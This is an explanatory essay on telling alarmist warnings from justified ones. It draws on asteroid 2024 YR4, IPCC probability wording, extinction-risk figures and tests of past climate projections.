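# How to judge whether a warning about a distant catastrophe is alarmist

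## What makes a warning alarmist rather than alarming

A warning about a distant catastrophe is a statement that something very bad may happen years or decades from now, made early enough for people to act on it. Scientists, officials and campaigners have issued such warnings about nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Opponents often call them alarmist, meaning that the speaker exaggerates the danger. This charge is difficult to check because the date is too far off to wait for, and if governments take the warning seriously they may prevent the harm, which makes a sound warning look the same as an unfounded one. A warning can also be right to give even if the harm never happens, since most things with a one-in-fifty chance don't occur.

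Asteroid 2024 YR4 prompted a warning of this kind, though for a nearer date than most. Astronomers discovered it on 27 December 2024 and, with only days of observations, had to project its path eight years ahead, to 22 December 2032. On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network notified the United Nations that the asteroid had a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth. It was the first such notice, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026), and the network sent it under a standing rule to report any object wider than about 10 metres whose chance of impact passes 1%. NASA's own estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of the asteroid's size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5% a day later and to 0.004% by the end of the month, according to NASA's *Latest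 Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

Asteroid 2024 YR4 did not change course while its estimated chance of hitting the Earth rose from 1.3% to 3.1% and then dropped sharply. If its possible positions on the day lie evenly along a line that crosses the Earth, the chance of impact is the Earth's width divided by the line's length. At 1.3% the line is about 77 Earths long, and at 3.1% about 32. New observations shorten the line, so the chance rises as long as the Earth is still on it and drops sharply once it isn't. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this pattern as typical. A 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon remained until early 2026, when new telescope images ruled that out too. NASA (2026) attributed the change to better knowledge of the orbit, not a shift in it.

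### Four ways to overstate a danger

A warning is alarmist when the person giving it claims more probability, severity, nearness or certainty than the evidence available at the time supports. These are separate faults, and the asteroid example can illustrate each of them.

A newspaper that reported in February 2025 that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would probably hit the Earth would have overstated the probability, since even at the peak the odds were about 31 to 1 against. A reporter who gave the correct odds but called the asteroid a threat to civilisation would have overstated the harm, because an object 40 to 90 metres across could have devastated a city or a region at most. Moving the possible impact from 2032 to "the next year or two" would have made the danger seem too near. People make this last mistake more easily with slow dangers, often by leaving out the date. "The seas will rise by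 several metres" describes a much more urgent danger if the rise takes a century than if it takes three thousand years.

Overstated certainty is harder to spot, because every number in the warning may be correct. A writer could report the 3.1% accurately and still mislead by presenting it as settled. When the estimate was 2.3%, NASA said that further observations might raise it or rule out the impact altogether. How likely an event is differs from how firm the evidence for that estimate is. A forecaster with three weeks of data and one with thirty years of data may both estimate 3%, but only the second should expect the estimate to be the same next month.

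Whether a warning is alarmist depends on the evidence available when it was given, not on what happened afterwards. If a commentator had declared on 29 January that impact was certain, and the asteroid had turned out to be on course for the Earth, the commentator would have been right about the event but still alarmist, because the evidence that day supported a 1.3% chance of impact. The network's notice was sound because it matched that evidence, although the asteroid will miss. Space Daily rejects the term "false alarm" for that notice, taking it as a reproach. In the neutral sense, a false alarm is a warning whose feared event did not happen. The notice about 2024 YR4 was a false alarm in this sense, but it was fully justified when the network gave it. The opposite is a missed alarm, a harm that happened when the warning was absent, too weak or ignored.

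This standard is hard to apply because it requires reconstructing what people knew at the time. A habitual exaggerator can always claim that the evidence looked worse back then, though that claim is harder to sustain over a long series of warnings.

### Risbey's test of the climate vocabulary

Most public warnings use adjectives rather than percentages, and an early attempt to separate the alarming from the alarmist dealt with those adjectives. It began with a complaint from Mike Hulme, then director of the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute. In *Chaotic world of climate truth* (2006), he objected that campaigners, politicians and some scientists now spoke of "catastrophic" climate change instead of climate change, and added "chaotic", "irreversible" and "rapid" as well. "Catastrophic for whom, for where, and by when?" he asked. Hulme accepted that the climate was warming.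 He thought the range of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100, then given by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was serious enough without the adjectives.

The climatologist James Risbey replied by taking the disputed words one at a time. Risbey (2008), in *The new climate discourse*, compared the ordinary meaning of each with the published science and judged it consistent, inconsistent or ambiguous. For some of the words he first had to supply a scale. He called a change rapid when it comes at least as fast as the affected system can respond, or in symbols

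τ_response ≥ τ_change

where each τ is a length of time. Farmers can switch crops within a few years, so a gradual warming is not rapid for them. Water engineers need decades to rebuild reservoirs and pipes, so for a city's water supply a drying over ten years is rapid.

Most usefully, Risbey treats a decision as urgent when the time left before the harm is about as short as the time needed to prevent it. For the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, he set the deadline at the moment when past emissions have made the melting unavoidable, because the oceans take decades to warm in response to emissions and the ice takes far longer to melt in response to the warming. He thought in 2008 that this moment might be only a decade or two away. Replacing power stations and vehicles would also take decades, so the decision could be urgent even though the flooding would arrive over centuries. Whether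 or not he was right about Greenland, the same reasoning applies to any slow danger, so a warning can call for immediate action on a harm three hundred years away without exaggerating how close it is.

Risbey's other verdicts were mixed. Greenland and West Antarctica hold enough vulnerable ice to raise the seas by roughly 7 and 5 metres. He wrote that "catastrophic" would fit on any reasonable reading if that happened within a few centuries, but would become ambiguous if it took millennia. "Worse than we thought" fitted the measured rise in sea level and the growth of emissions, but not climate sensitivity (the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide), because the usual estimate had hardly moved in a century. He found "chaotic" somewhat strong, but on balance he judged the vocabulary consistent with the science.

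This exercise has two weaknesses. Risbey called it subjective and told his readers at the start that he believed the more alarming assessment. The larger weakness is that a word without a number can easily be "consistent with the science". If a rapid collapse of the ice is possible, "catastrophic" passes whether the chance is 5% or 50%. So the method can catch a warning that exaggerates the harm or dates it too early, but it will miss a good deal of inflated probability. In an interview for Joubert's *War of Words* (2020), Risbey stood by the terms but granted that they were vague ("What is 'rapid'? Relative to what?") and that scientists had to work harder to supply the context.

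Risbey also distinguished the two labels differently, calling talk alarmist if it presents the problem as beyond control and alarming if it presents the problem as grave but still avoidable. Telling people that nothing can be done, when the evidence suggests they still have time to act, is a real fault, but it is only one kind of overstated certainty. His definition misses speakers who wildly exaggerate a danger while insisting that there is still time to stop it.

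### Predictions, projections and scenarios

For distant dangers, asking "if what?" matters as much as asking Hulme's "by when?" A prediction is a statement of what will happen, with or without a probability, such as "The world will warm by 3°C by 2100." A projection is a statement of what would happen if certain conditions held, such as "If emissions follow this path, the world will warm by 3°C by 2100." A scenario is one described path of those conditions, usually without a probability. In this example, the scenario is the emissions path.

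The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* states that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. Under the panel's definition, reproduced in *Climate projection* by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a projection depends on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realized". Specialists do not use these terms consistently. *"Prediction" or "Projection"?* (Bray, 2013) cites a survey of climate scientists that Bray and Hans von Storch published in 2009. About 29% of respondents associated projections with probable developments, and about 20% associated predictions with merely possible ones, both contrary to the official guidelines. If this many experts mix up the terms, journalists will too. Anyone who omits a projection's assumptions turns a conditional statement into an unconditional one, and may overstate the probability of a catastrophe without changing any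 figures.

The same confusion also leads people to blame others unfairly for past warnings. Rice (2025), in *Getting climate risk wrong*, took issue with the environmental writer Ted Nordhaus, who had explained why he stopped being a climate catastrophist. Nordhaus argued, as Rice summarises it, that people once thought the world was heading for 5°C of warming and now expect something more like 3°C, yet many scientists and advocates are as alarmed as before. The drop from 5°C to 3°C does not by itself show that anyone was alarmist. The old figure could have gone beyond its evidence, or it could have been a sound projection from conditions that have since changed.

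### The boy who cried "5% chance of wolf"

When a warning gives a probability, there are better ways to judge it than a dictionary definition. One is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Calibration is not enough on its own. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. That forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The 30% is a base rate, meaning how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable cases. It is the natural starting point before considering what is special about today.

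People misjudge calibration badly when probabilities are low. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a short story posted on an online forum, illustrates this by changing the old fable. The boy cries that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find no wolf and decide that he is an alarmist. Fewer come the second time. The third time nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all.

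Suppose that the boy is perfectly calibrated and that his cries are independent of one another. Each has a 95% chance of producing no wolf, so the chance of a run of false alarms is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for every cry:

0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51
0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Suppose a boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf, and a wolf does come after 5% of his warnings. He will give thirteen false alarms in a row about half the time, and twenty in a row 36% of the time. Villagers who stop listening after two have learned almost nothing about his accuracy. A second boy also says "5%", but a wolf comes after only one in 200 of his warnings, so he exaggerates the risk tenfold. He will give thirteen false alarms in a row 94% of the time. That makes thirteen false alarms less than twice as likely from him as from the first boy, and it takes about fifty to make the ratio ten to one. Exaggeration is much easier to detect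 in a boy who says "95%", because if he were calibrated, he would give three false alarms in a row only once in 8,000 times.

A string of failed warnings is strong evidence against forecasters who said the disaster was nearly certain, but weak evidence against those who said it was unlikely but possible. A reader judging a record of false alarms therefore needs to know which claim the forecasters made.

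The parable assumes that the boy is calibrated, which the villagers cannot know. A boy who had noticed that "5%" is high enough to draw a crowd and low enough never to be refuted could go on saying it for years, and his false alarms would be as consistent with that estimate as an honest boy's. The villagers would need other evidence, such as how often wolves come into the valley, how accurate the boy is about foxes and stray dogs, and whether there are tracks by the stream. Warnings about catastrophes decades away are even harder to judge. There may be only one warning, or a dozen that all rest on the same evidence, in which case they are not independent and the calculations above do not apply.

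The villagers' mistake was understatement, which means claiming less probability, severity, nearness or certainty than the evidence supports. It is as much an error as alarmism. An official who said in January 2025 that the asteroid 2024 YR4 needed no watching would have understated the danger, even though the asteroid will pass by harmlessly. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to understate, so it is not safe to assume that experts tend to exaggerate.

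To judge a warning, a reader first finds the exact claim, separates its conditions from its predictions, and notes the ranges it gives. The reader then compares the claim with base rates and past warnings, and checks how accurate the forecasters' earlier predictions were. Finally, the reader can look for signs to check before the predicted date, and ask whether the alarm fits the odds and the stakes.

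## Finding the claim behind the headline

Readers can't judge a warning until they know exactly what it claims, and a headline seldom has room for that. The first step is to rewrite the warning so that it states the event, how severe the event must be to count, the date by which it would happen, its probability, the conditions that probability depends on, and the source of the claim. The International Asteroid Warning Network's notice about asteroid 2024 YR4 needs almost no rewriting. It gave a 1.3% probability that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It needed no threshold, because an asteroid either hits or misses, and no condition unless somebody was planning to deflect the asteroid.

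Most warnings take more work to pin down. Decision analysts check the wording with a clairvoyance test. They imagine someone who can see the whole future but cannot ask what the speaker meant, and ask whether that person could tell if the claim came true. Alastair McIntosh, an honorary professor at the University of Glasgow, quotes two examples in a 2020 article for the climate science website RealClimate. Jem Bendell, a business-school professor, warned of "inevitable near-term social collapse" because of climate change. A clairvoyant who saw power cuts, food riots and a fallen government in one country would not know whether to count that as collapse, so the claim fails the test. Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist, predicted in 2018 that there would be "no humans on Earth by 2026". That claim is false, but it passes because the test only checks clarity. A clairvoyant also cannot check a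 probability, since an event with a 10% chance may or may not happen.

Vague dates also make reassuring forecasts hard to disprove. Peter Taylor, a wildlife ecologist, argued in a 2009 book that 2002 to 2007 marked a turning point, after which glaciers would begin to grow. When McIntosh asked him about a decade later whether he still expected cooling, Taylor wrote of record warmth and put the next ice age 300 to 400 years away.

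Forecasting tournaments have to apply the test because somebody must score the answers. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyses 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics. The American intelligence research agency that set the questions had to word each one precisely enough for judges to record an outcome later. It could ask whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date, but not whether the situation there would get worse.

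Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "Atlantic current could collapse, scientists warn", based on a sentence in the IPCC's 2007 report. The current is the meridional overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. The panel thought it "very unlikely" that the circulation "will undergo a large abrupt transition during the 21st century". The sentence is old, but psychologists have studied how people read it.

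| Part | In the headline | In the IPCC's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A collapse | A transition of the overturning circulation |
| Threshold | None | "Large" and "abrupt", without figures |
| Date | None | By the end of the 21st century |
| Probability | "Could" | "Very unlikely", which the panel defines as below 10% |
| Condition | None | None |
| Source | "Scientists" | The IPCC, 2007 |

A full version might read, "According to the IPCC's 2007 report, if emissions follow a stated path, there is less than a 10% chance that the circulation will lose 80% of its flow within thirty years at some time before 2101." Someone who knew the future could say whether that was true. But the IPCC didn't choose the figures of 80% and thirty years or give a probability for them. A loss of 80% is presumably less likely than a loss of 40%, so readers can't simply apply the 10% figure to a different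 threshold. Where the source doesn't specify a detail, readers shouldn't fill it in, and they should be wary of anyone who quotes the claim as if it were complete.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) pointed out in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* that two people can disagree about this sentence because they understand "very unlikely" differently or because they picture different changes in the ocean. A vague event may also affect how people read the probability. In their study, readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability for the "most extreme hot nights" than for a 4-metre rise in sea level, though the two events differ in more than vagueness.

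### "Could", "likely" and "unlikely"

Anything with a chance above zero "could" happen. The asteroid could have hit the Earth when the estimate was 3.1%, and it still could when the estimate was 0.004%, almost 800 times smaller. A reporter who writes "could" therefore leaves out the probability, and readers will supply their own. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies and 52 expressions, which found that people agree fairly well about what most probability words mean, with the exception of "possible". On average, people take "possible" to mean a chance between 35% and 60%, according to earlier work cited by Juanchich and Sirota (2017) in *How much will the sea level rise?*. So a writer who calls a disaster "possible", meaning only that nobody can rule it out, may leave readers thinking it is about as likely as not. The IPCC's official list of probability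 terms doesn't include "possible", yet Juanchich and Sirota counted it 355 times in one of the panel's reports, compared with 80 for "unlikely".

Misreadings of this kind have had serious consequences. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but their written report told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report expected readers to take that as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. Friedman and colleagues, who recount the episode, also replaced forecasters' exact percentages with the broad bands that common phrases stand for, and found that the forecasts consistently became less accurate.

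The IPCC tries to avoid the problem by giving its words fixed meanings. Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers take them that way. They recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences from the 2007 report, some with the wording altered. For each sentence the volunteers gave the probability they thought the authors had intended, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words. A second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a range of numbers beside each phrase, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one. The median answers were:

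| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Words only in the sentence | Words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the extreme phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50%. A heatwave trend that the panel calls "very likely" sounds less certain to them than the panel intended, and a collapse of the ocean circulation that it calls "very unlikely" sounds several times more probable. Readers can therefore underestimate a probable danger and overestimate a remote one even when the scientists have not exaggerated. Access to the definitions barely helped. Only 6% of the people who could look them up gave a range for "very likely" that lay wholly above 90%, compared with 3% of those who could not.

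The 33% for "very unlikely" is probably too high as a general figure. The researchers reversed some sentences to get equal numbers of each phrase, so one stated that it was very unlikely that hot extremes "will not continue to become more frequent". Anyone who lost track of the two negatives could have given a high number, although the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences with the same phrase. Pooled results from many studies, collected in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), give 11.6% for "very unlikely", 19.8% for "unlikely" and 85.3% for "very likely", much closer to the panel's scale. But other research has found large overestimates at the low end. In a study of 120 patients on statins, described in the review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, patients estimated that a side effect would occur 18.0% of the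 time when it was described as "rare", but 2.1% of the time when they were given the equivalent number.

Budescu's group later repeated the climate test on a larger scale, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). Fordham University reported that most people took one "very likely" sentence to mean about 70%. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that printing the numbers next to the words raised the share of readings that matched the IPCC's meaning from 27% to 40%, which means most readings still did not match.

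One IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no reason to change the terms. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma, who covered the study for the science news site SciDev.Net, that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and that none had raised any serious objection. This is weak evidence, because people who misread a phrase usually don't know it, just as Kennedy didn't object to "a fair chance". Officials who work with the reports may well read them better than the public does, but their lack of objections doesn't show that they do.

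Even readers who correctly translate probability phrases into numbers may treat the two differently. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) offered 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that could win 200 pence. Some were told the chance of winning in IPCC phrases and others in percentages, and all were asked the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket. At medium and high chances, people given phrases would accept less, even if they had translated the phrases as intended. This suggests that a glossary will not make words and numbers interchangeable, but the result may not hold for catastrophes, because the tickets offered a prize and people often treat uncertainty about losses differently.

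Asking a chatbot what a report meant doesn't solve the problem either. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports that language models interpret phrases like "unlikely" much as people do, but that a model's prior assumptions about the event affect its answer considerably more than a person's would.

### From a range to a single number

"Up to" can obscure the likely size of an effect, much as "could" can obscure its probability. If projections of sea level rise range from 10 to 18 inches, a reporter can truthfully write that the sea may rise "by up to 18 inches". An editor can then shorten that to "Sea to rise 18 inches", which presents the top of the range as the finding. Juanchich and Sirota found that ordinary people do much the same, even without journalists' obvious incentive.

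In the first of four experiments, 93 Americans saw a bar chart of projections for sea level rise by 2100. The projections ranged from 10 to 18 inches, with most near the middle and only one in ten at the top value. One group then filled in the blank in "It is unlikely that the sea will rise ... inches". Nine in ten of them chose a value at the edge of the chart's range or beyond it, and 77% chose the top value or higher. Many chose a rise greater than any projection. When the sentence gave a probability "between 10% and 33%" instead of the word "unlikely", only 15% chose an extreme value.

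The people who picked a rise that no model produces were technically right to call it unlikely. But listeners take "unlikely" to mean about 20%, so a sentence meant to reassure them can exaggerate the danger by leading them to think that a rise found in none of the projections has a one-in-five chance of happening.

The participants also overestimated the chance of the outcomes they had picked. Across the three wordings in the first experiment, the rise they chose appeared in 13.9% of the projections on average, but they gave it a 36.0% chance. The figures were 31.2% and 55.3% for sentences about a medium probability ("possible"), and 28% and 72% for sentences about a very high one ("virtually certain").

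This second result is shakier than the first, because "the sea will rise 12 inches" can mean exactly 12 inches or at least 12. In the chart, 20% of the projections showed a rise of exactly 12 inches, and 90% showed at least 12. On the "at least" reading, the error for very high probabilities almost disappears, since about 74% of the projections reached the values that people chose. The averages for the verbal "unlikely" sentence are also close, at 20.6% and 24.6%, but they combine people who chose the bottom of the range, which every projection reached, with people who chose values above the top, which none did. The preference for extremes doesn't depend on which reading is used. Over all four experiments, 59% of those completing a purely verbal prediction chose an extreme value, and their beliefs about climate change did not predict the choice, so an exaggerated figure is poor evidence that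 the person quoting it has a cause to promote.

Recent work has confirmed the preference. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 people in Britain saw a graph of how many models supported each level of sea-level rise. Of those asked which level was "unlikely", 60% chose one that no model supported, compared with 11% of those asked which level there was "a small possibility" of. Yet the two groups gave the phrases similar probabilities, 24% and 19%. The 86% of participants who answered three questions about the graph correctly chose extreme values as often as the rest, so misreading it was not the cause.

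Wording can also make people discount a danger. In the same experiment, 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility". Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less willing to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". A 20% chance of a landslide is a good reason to leave. In a further experiment with 802 people, however, the choice of phrase made no measurable difference to how concerned they felt, so its effect on alarm is uncertain.

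### Lost conditions and borrowed numbers

Readers can tell from a range that the answer is uncertain, but they can't tell when a condition has been left out. Writers who call the very high emissions scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual" have in effect dropped the condition that emissions follow that path. The same thing happened with influenza in 2004. A health economist at the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) fed assumptions about a fairly mild pandemic into a computer program, which returned 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News organisations widely reported this as the number of deaths the CDC "predicted" from bird flu, according to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an email that the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman wrote to a journalist and later published.

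"Doubles the risk" can describe a rise from one in a million to two in a million or from 20% to 40%, and only the second should change many people's plans. A reader given a relative risk therefore also needs the baseline risk it multiplies and the period both cover. The period matters because a yearly risk of 0.1% and a risk of about 1% per decade can feel different even when they are the same danger.

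Sandman's main example combines a ratio with a number taken from another source. In April 2016 *The Atlantic* reported that human extinction was over five times as likely to kill the average person as a car accident was. The magazine took the comparison from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by the Global Priorities Project. About one American in 9,395 dies in a crash each year, or roughly 0.01%. The report put the yearly chance of human extinction at 0.1%, which is more than nine times as high, so "over five times" looked cautious.

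The 0.1% came from the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned. Its economists had to decide how much weight to give people in the distant future. One reason to give them slightly less is that they may never exist, so the economists assumed a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would die out. They needed a figure for their model and did not derive this one from evidence about pandemics, wars or asteroids.

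The assumption looks more alarming when someone extends it over a century. If the chance is 0.1% every year, humanity survives each year with a probability of 0.999, and the chance of extinction within a hundred years is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

The calculation is correct, but it adds no evidence, and it relies on another assumption, that the risk stays the same for a hundred years. "A 9.5% chance of extinction this century" sounds like a research finding, and a reader who sees only that phrase is unlikely to realise that the number comes from a setting in an economic model.

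A few words made most of the change. According to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the 2016 report first wrote that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance, which was technically defensible. A full-page summary quotation in the same report then called the number an "estimate", and *The Atlantic* built its article on it. After a critic on Tumblr found the mistake, the Global Priorities Project published a correction that linked to the critic's post, and *The Atlantic* rewrote its text. However, the magazine's correction gave the assumption as a ".01 chance", or 1%, which is ten times too high.

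The fault here was overstated certainty. The comparison with car crashes gave a number that someone had chosen for convenience the same weight as decades of accident records. Nobody showed that the real risk was below 0.1% a year, however, and the Global Priorities Project had said elsewhere in its report that robust estimates were impossible. Its broader argument also still holds, since people who wear seat belts against a small yearly risk can reasonably ask for precautions against a small risk of extinction.

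### Roger Hallam's six billion deaths

Unlike the extinction figure, a death toll given by Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest movement Extinction Rebellion, apparently did not appear in its source. In a 2019 manifesto, Hallam cited "one recent scientific opinion" for a warning that climate change would kill 6 to 7 billion people "within the next generation or two". His footnote cited a 2017 paper by the climate scientists Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan about ways to keep warming well below 2°C. The paper makes no such claim, according to McIntosh, who describes the number as Hallam's own extrapolation from a world 5°C warmer.

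Hallam repeated the claim to the BBC in August 2019, speaking of the "slaughter, death and starvation of 6 billion people this century" and adding that this was what "the science predicts". Of the six parts of a claim, this version has an event, a number and a date, though the date has moved from a generation or two to the end of the century. It omits the condition of 5°C of warming. It uses "predicts" instead of giving a probability, which most listeners will take as near certainty, and it cites only "the science" as its source.

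The event also has to be defined more precisely before a clairvoyant could judge whether it happened. One reader of McIntosh's article estimated that, at an average of 90 million deaths a year, about 6.3 billion people will die by 2100 anyway. Hallam evidently meant additional deaths caused by climate change. To count those, the clairvoyant would have to know how many people would have died in a cooler world, which is harder to determine than how many died in this one. A careful version of the claim would include a rule for deciding when a death from famine or war counts as caused by climate change.

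The website Climate Feedback asked a panel of experts about Hallam's prediction. Their replies ranged from "an illustration of a worst-case scenario" to "wild speculation". The climate scientist Ken Caldeira said he knew of no model or analysis in good peer-reviewed literature indicating a substantial probability of 6 billion deaths this century. These replies show that Hallam claimed scientific support he did not have, which makes his warning alarmist whatever happens by 2100. They don't prove such a disaster impossible, and climate models simulate wars and failed states poorly, if at all.

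An activist friend of McIntosh's defended this style of warning by saying that it shocks people into changing how they live. Perhaps it does, but that doesn't show whether the evidence supports the claim. Hallam could have presented the same fear as his own judgement about a 5°C world, and readers could then have asked how he reached it. Bendell made this kind of change in July 2020. The first edition of his paper told readers to expect "an inevitable near term social collapse", and the second edition qualified this with "what I believe to be".

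## Testing a projection that depends on what people do

Comparing a conditional warning with what later happened can mislead. Suppose an engineer warns that a reservoir will run dry in ten years if the town's demand for water keeps growing by 5% a year. Demand grows more slowly, and after ten years the reservoir is half full. The engineer may have understood the reservoir well and been wrong only about the town's demand. Or suppose demand grows more slowly but the reservoir still runs dry in ten years, because there was much less rain than the engineer assumed. The warning then looks accurate, although the engineer was wrong about both demand and rainfall.

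A mistake about how the world responds to given conditions is a model error. A mistake about the conditions themselves is an assumption error. If the response is roughly proportional to the conditions, the two multiply:

projected change ÷ actual change = model error × assumption error

Here each error is the projected value divided by the actual one, so 1 means no error. If a model responds 50% too strongly (1.5) to conditions that are a third too weak (0.67), the two errors multiply to about 1 and the projection is almost exactly right.

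### Seventeen climate projections, tested twice

Climate projections suit this kind of check because they combine physics with guesses about human behaviour, and some are now over fifty years old. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, collected 17 projections of global average temperature, the earliest from 1970. They left the IPCC's 2007 report out of the main count because ten years of data was too little to judge it. They compared each of the others with the temperatures measured from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection.

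The first test compared the projected rate of warming with the measured rate. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Of the 17 projections, ten passed, four overestimated the warming and three underestimated it.

The second test allows for the assumptions. Forcing is the change that an outside influence, such as added carbon dioxide, makes to the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and the energy it loses to space. Its unit is the watt per square metre. In eight of the 17 projections, the assumed forcing was significantly stronger or weaker than the best estimates of what followed. So Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed per unit of forcing, and did the same for the real world:

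TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT/ΔF

ΔT is the warming over the period, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, set at 3.7 watts per square metre. Multiplying F₂ₓ by ΔT/ΔF gives the transient climate response (TCR), roughly the warming the world would reach by the time carbon dioxide had doubled. If a model warms by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, its TCR is 1.85°C. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

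The best-known of them is the one that the NASA climate scientist James Hansen published in 1988, the year he testified to the US Senate about global warming. Hansen offered three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, "perhaps the most plausible". It overestimated the warming that followed by about 54%. But its forcing also rose 27% faster than the real forcing did, mainly because Hansen had assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, the family of gases that includes the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in spray cans and refrigerators. F₂ₓ is the same for the model and the real world, so it cancels out:

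model error = 1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21

The wrong assumption therefore accounts for a little more than half of the overshoot, and the model warmed about 21% too much for the forcing it received. That excess is within the uncertainty of the observations. Part of it may also come from the comparison, because the model figures are air temperatures everywhere, while the measured record uses water temperatures over the oceans. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that this difference makes models look about 7% too warm. Correcting for it would reduce the 21% to about 13%.

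They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than forecasting no change. The table compares Scenario B with three older projections, by the climate scientists J. Murray Mitchell, John Sawyer, and Ichtiaque Rasool with Stephen Schneider.

| Projection | Score on temperature | Score on warming per unit of forcing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
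| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Close on both |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 | Forcing too high |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 | Model too sensitive, forcing too low |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 | Model not sensitive enough |

Mitchell's projection has one of the best temperature scores of the 17 because two errors cancelled out. Similar errors partly cancelled in several other models of the 1970s. These models left out the heat that the deep ocean takes up, which made them warm too readily, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. A ranking based on temperature alone would put Mitchell far above Hansen, although Hansen's model had the better physics. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, Gavin Schmidt (2019), a co-author of the study, calls even Sawyer's accuracy somewhat fortuitous.

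The average skill score was 0.69 on both tests, even though the number of passes rose from ten to 14. The correction helped projections like Hansen's but revealed errors in ones like Mitchell's. It also brought in the uncertainty about past forcing, which widened the margins and made it easier for a projection to count as "consistent". One 1970 projection passed the second test with a score that could lie anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94. The 17 projections are also not independent, because three come from Hansen's 1988 model and two from an earlier model of his. The study is good evidence against the charge that climate models have systematically exaggerated warming, but weaker evidence that any particular model was right.

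### McKitrick's objections

The economist Ross McKitrick, writing on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, argued that the second test hardly tests anything. In his analysis, temperature settles around a trend line, but forcing drifts upwards without settling around one. Fitting a straight line between two such different series can produce a close match and narrow error margins by accident. McKitrick repeated the calculation for the models from 1988 onwards, mostly using changes from one year to the next. The models still did not differ significantly from the observations, but the margins for the observations were now wide enough to include zero and even negative warming. He concluded that the records were too short to give a valid TCR.

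McKitrick conceded that his method discards a lot of information. Because it cannot rule out a zero response to greenhouse gases, it could hardly have detected a model that was 20% too sensitive. If his objection is sound, it makes the 14 passes weaker evidence for the models but does not show that the models overestimated warming.

McKitrick's other objection does point towards exaggeration. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world in 1992, near the start of the period, which made the measured warming look steeper. McKitrick removed the effects of volcanoes and of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, using one temperature record where Hausfather and colleagues had used five. The measured trend fell from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade, compared with 0.28°C in Scenario B. After dividing out the 27% error in forcing, the model's warming rate is still about 10% too high against the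 first trend and 47% too high against the second.

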